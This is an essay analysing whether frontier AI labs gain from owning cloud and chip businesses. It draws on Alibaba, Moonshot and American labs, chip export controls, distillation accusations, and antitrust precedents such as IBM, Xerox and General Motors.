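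Alibaba, however, is partly separating its chip unit, T-Head. In November it announced that T-Head had filed for its own listing in Hong Kong, which could raise $2 billion to $3 billion. Alibaba expects to keep T-Head as a subsidiary. It said the listing would help T-Head raise money independently and strengthen its ties with customers and suppliers, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO*. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, had filed in January. Both companies evidently want control of their chip designers but also see advantages in giving them some independence.

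Chinese regulators have also acted against Alibaba. In November 2020 they halted the listing of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, and in April 2021 they imposed a $2.8 billion antitrust fine on Alibaba for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites. *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), from Robert Atkinson's think tank ITIF, asserts that no economy outside the English-speaking world would dare to attack its own national champions, which is hard to reconcile with these actions. ITIF could reply that Beijing punished conduct and did not order a breakup. Still, tough enforcement did not keep Alibaba from becoming a leading AI developer. It released its first Qwen model two years after the fine, though nobody knows whether it would have got further without the crackdown.

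### Do integrated firms build the best models?

In China, the integrated firms have at most a narrow lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out shortly before Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and was larger. Qwen3.8-Max ranked higher on some tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max, Its Most Capable AI Model Yet*. In November, Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max had beaten Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding. Since Alibaba chose and ran many of these comparisons, a small advantage may not mean much.

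Huawei and Baidu are better evidence that integration is not enough to produce a leading model. They own as many layers as Alibaba, but neither has a model as highly regarded as Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek. Huawei's main contribution to Chinese AI has been its chips.

The American record supports the same conclusion. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google is the most integrated of the American firms and Anthropic the least. In Alibaba's own evaluation in August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results varied a lot between tests. Qwen beat Fable 86.6 to 84.6 on a command-line test but lost 88.8 to 73.5 on a hard software-engineering test.

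Google is not well ahead of Anthropic, nor is Alibaba well ahead of Moonshot, which suggests that integration does not decide who builds the best models. With so few developers to compare, talent or luck could hide a real advantage of integration, but that advantage would have to be fairly small for a lab that rents its computers to overcome it.

Owning a cloud may help more with winning users. Alibaba says it plans to turn the popularity of its open Qwen models into cloud revenue by giving them away and earning money when companies run them on its machines. When an independent lab gives away its weights, other companies' clouds earn most of that money. For Americans who worry that the rest of the world will build on Chinese AI, this is one of the better arguments for keeping a cloud and a lab together. But integration is neither necessary for openness nor a guarantee of it, since DeepSeek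 and Moonshot have published their weights without owning large clouds, and Alibaba kept its best model closed in November.

### Integration as a response to scarce chips

Alibaba says integrating T-Head's chips closely with its own models has made its AI business more efficient. This is plausible because engineers who design a chip and a model together can fit one to the other, as Google has done with its TPUs. But Alibaba has not published a comparison showing how much it gains.

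Integration also makes Chinese firms less dependent on chips that a foreign government can stop them from buying, a benefit that matters much less in the United States. An American lab that wants more computing power can negotiate with Nvidia, Google and Amazon, while a Chinese lab cannot count on buying the best foreign chips at any price. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is older than the broad American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, so it did not start as a response to them. But the controls have made it much more important to Alibaba.

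American export controls have also shown the limits of Alibaba's integration. In November 2026 the American government moved to close a gap that had let Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies use advanced chips, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*. The new rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are outside China. Investors became more doubtful that Alibaba could train and run its next generation of models. The rule would have worried them less if T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, could already replace foreign chips.

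A chip shortage may hurt independent Chinese labs more than Alibaba, which owns a chip designer. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. A long shortage could therefore give Alibaba a clear lead over Moonshot. That would show that owning a chip designer is useful under an embargo, but not that Anthropic, which faces no embargo, needs to own one.

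Access to chips explains the gap between American and Chinese AI models better than ownership does. Integrated and independent developers in China face the same chip shortage, and both trail the best American models by some months. Both kinds of developer in the United States have had far more computing power. Separating Gemini from Google would not end the American lead in chips unless it slowed the design of better TPUs.

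Corrigan thinks the controls also pushed DeepSeek towards cheaper methods. If so, it is hard to know what the gap would have been without the controls.

### Distillation of American models

Some of China's progress may have come from distillation, which here means training models on the answers of American ones. Distillation requires access to a model but not to its weights, so even a very secure data centre does not prevent it. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using it to build competing models.

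On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several.

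The American official has reason to favor the larger estimate because it supports tougher measures, while people close to the Chinese labs have reason to favor the smaller one. Distillation also cannot fully explain the Chinese labs' progress, because a developer still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it on another model's answers.

But on either estimate, the accusation weakens the argument for copying Alibaba's structure. The accused include an integrated company and two labs without clouds, so distillation does not seem to depend on who owns the data centres. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close behind, then integration is not. The remedy would be to detect suspicious customers and share warnings about them, which separate companies could also do.

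Distillation does create a different problem for a breakup, because it makes a frontier model less profitable to build. Competitors can cheaply imitate part of the model soon after its release. A company with other income can tolerate the lower profits for longer than a lab that depends on its models for revenue.

### Who would pay for the next generation?

A defender of integration can still argue that Anthropic's and Moonshot's success in building excellent models without owning a cloud business is a poor guide to the future, because each generation of models costs more than the last. In the June quarter, Alibaba's capital spending was 75% higher than a year before, and its model unit's loss was more than four times as large. An independent lab with losses like these has to keep persuading investors to fund it, whereas Alibaba's management can decide to bear them.

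Income from other businesses would matter most in a slump. If investors lost confidence in AI for two years, independent American labs might have to cut back their training, while Alibaba could keep funding its own with money from its shopping business. Google could do the same with money from advertising, but only if it still owned Gemini.

The independent labs already rely on cloud owners' money, so their success is weak evidence that they could succeed without it. Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes would deny American labs a source of funding that Moonshot could still use.

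I would be easy to conclude from this that the giants have all the money they need.

Alibaba is an integrated firm, but it still relies on outside investors to help pay for its data centres. It sold $10 billion of new shares in August for that purpose, and it is listing T-Head, its chip unit, partly to raise more. In the September quarter it spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in. By then its shares had fallen about 40% in the year, partly because investors disliked the spending. Anthropic's listing shows that public investors will also finance an independent lab, at least in good times.

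The argument about money is therefore stronger against a ban on investment than against a ban on ownership. A cloud company could hold a minority stake without votes, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, and the lab would keep its own management and remain free to buy computing elsewhere. A law could allow stakes like these, or phase them out only once labs had found other investors. But such a stake would not give the lab a parent company committed to covering its losses in a bad year.

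### Schumpeter and Arrow on competition

This debate reflects an old dispute in economics over whether market power encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter suggested in the 1940s that large firms with market power might innovate more than firms in competitive markets, because they have money for research and can expect to keep the profits from it. Both sides quote him, since the phrase "creative destruction" is also his. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention, because profits from the new product partly replace those the monopolist already earns. Sitaraman relies on Arrow's side.

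Both can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. A monopolist earns $100 million from its current model. A better model would cost $80 million to develop, earn $150 million and make the current one worthless.

| Who is deciding | Earnings without the new model | Earnings with it | Gain | Worth spending $80 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist that feels safe | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million | No |
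| A newcomer | $0 | $150 million | $150 million | Yes |
| A monopolist that expects a newcomer to replace it | $0 | $150 million | $150 million | Yes |
| A newcomer that expects others to copy its model | $0 | $60 million | $60 million | No |

Arrow argued that a safe monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a newcomer. Schumpeter's supporters can reply that a newcomer has less incentive if it expects others to copy it, roughly as distillation lets rivals copy a lab's model, and that it may be unable to raise the $80 million at all. A threatened monopolist behaves like the newcomer, so a large firm can be a keen innovator as long as someone might overtake it.

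Frontier AI firms do not look like monopolists protected from competition. Google has to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not it owns a cloud business. A vertical split would not add another frontier lab, so Arrow's argument that competition encourages innovation supports a split only indirectly, where a cloud company could otherwise hold back the labs that depend on it.

China's example does not settle the dispute in Schumpeter's favor either, because its AI industry looks more like a protected market with many competitors than a single protected champion. Beijing kept out American internet companies, which helped Alibaba and Baidu grow, but it did not shield them from each other. Alibaba now has to compete with Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

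### IBM, Japan and Detroit

Sitaraman borrows a comparison of the American and Japanese computer industries from Tim Wu. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and pursued the case for 13 years, during which IBM avoided conduct that might look anticompetitive. This gave Microsoft, Apple and the software company Lotus room to grow. Japan backed its large electronics companies, such as NEC, Panasonic and Toshiba, and did not produce equals to these American firms in personal computing.

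ITIF reads the IBM case the opposite way. It thinks the lawsuit made IBM's managers timid, so they stopped focusing on competitors, and that the company is now much weaker than it was. Both accounts can be true. IBM lost its dominance, but other American companies took over and kept the United States ahead in computing, which matters more for national security than IBM's own position.

IBM's decision to sell software separately from its machines is the part of its history closest to a vertical split. In *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, Wu credits the antitrust case with helping an independent software industry develop. IBM did not have to give up its own software, so this is better evidence for unbundling than for divestiture.

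Wu also compares four American industries. The government brought major antitrust cases in computing and telecommunications but largely left the car and aircraft industries alone. Between 1960 and 2007, computing and software grew by roughly 20% to 35% a year, and telecommunications and IT services by 6% to 8%. The car industry grew by 2.4% a year and aerospace by 1.2%, both slower than the economy as a whole.

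Four industries are too few to prove much, and Wu accepts that the technology itself may explain the difference. Computer chips improved faster than any car engine could, and probably would have under almost any antitrust policy. Japan's record is also mixed. Its electronics giants were overtaking American chip makers in the 1980s, which is why Washington formed SEMATECH.

A large company can end competition among its own teams, as General Motors did in the 1960s. Three of its divisions were each developing a small car to compete with imports. Headquarters cancelled two of the projects to avoid duplication and kept the third, which became the Chevrolet Vega, a car with oil leaks, rust and engine fires. Japanese companies took much of the market. Wu thinks that breaking up General Motors might have produced more serious attempts at a small car. AI research could be narrowed in the same way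 if one owner decides which approach gets the computing power, though a company can also keep rival teams if its managers see their value.

The US aircraft industry was vertically separated, a precedent that has had little attention in the debate about AI. In 1934, after a scandal over airmail contracts, Congress barred aircraft manufacturers from owning airlines. Boeing had belonged to a group that built aircraft and ran airlines. American manufacturers went on to lead the world in passenger jets. The separation did not prevent that lead, but it can't be credited with it either, because military research paid for much of the technology.

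Wu names two ways antitrust could weaken a country. It could deny a company the scale it needs to compete abroad, or open a market that foreign companies then exploit. Both risks are more serious if, as Lewis worries in his essay for CSIS, the gains from antitrust would come too late. The IBM case took 13 years, while Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max within three months of the version before it. An American lab that lost a year to a badly planned separation could fall several generations behind.

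### What happened to Xerox

Xerox is the best historical example for opponents of antitrust. In 1972 the FTC accused the company, which had close to 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers, of using more than 2,000 patents to keep others out. A 1975 settlement required Xerox to license its copier patents to anyone. Each company could have three licences free, and Xerox could charge up to 1.5% of the licensee's revenue for additional licences.

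ITIF says that Xerox's share of the American market fell below 14% within four years and that Japanese companies gained most of what it lost. It does not say whether this is a share of units sold or of revenue, which matters because the Japanese companies sold small, cheap copiers, while Xerox sold mostly to customers who needed large ones.

To measure the settlement's effect on invention, the economist Robin Mamrak compared patents in the kinds of technology that Xerox had to license with patents in other kinds, before and after the settlement. Companies other than Xerox filed about 160 more US patent applications a year in the affected fields, an increase of 1.4%. As Mamrak explained in ProMarket, the whole increase came from Japanese companies, and the settlement had no measurable effect on patenting by American companies. Xerox itself patented only slightly less, which does not fit R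 Street's description of a company paralysed by the case.

The Japanese companies did well because they made a kind of copier that Xerox had neglected. American customers got cheaper machines and more choice. The country as a whole may have gained, but the settlement failed if the aim was to keep American companies in the lead. ITIF adds that the winners then came from an allied country, whereas today they might be Chinese.

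Compulsory licensing carries a serious risk of helping foreign rivals. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) describes the remedy as most useful where patents are the main barrier and newcomers are ready to use the technology. Chinese AI developers would certainly be ready. An order that made Google publish Gemini's weights, or license its TPU designs to anyone, could help Alibaba as the Xerox settlement helped Canon and Ricoh.

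A vertical split does not have to transfer anything to a competitor. If Gemini became a separate company, its weights would stay secret and Alibaba would have no right to them. The lesson of Xerox applies more to remedies that force a company to share with competitors. A court can limit even those remedies to approved recipients, as Judge Mehta did when he barred companies that pose a national-security risk from receiving Google's search data.
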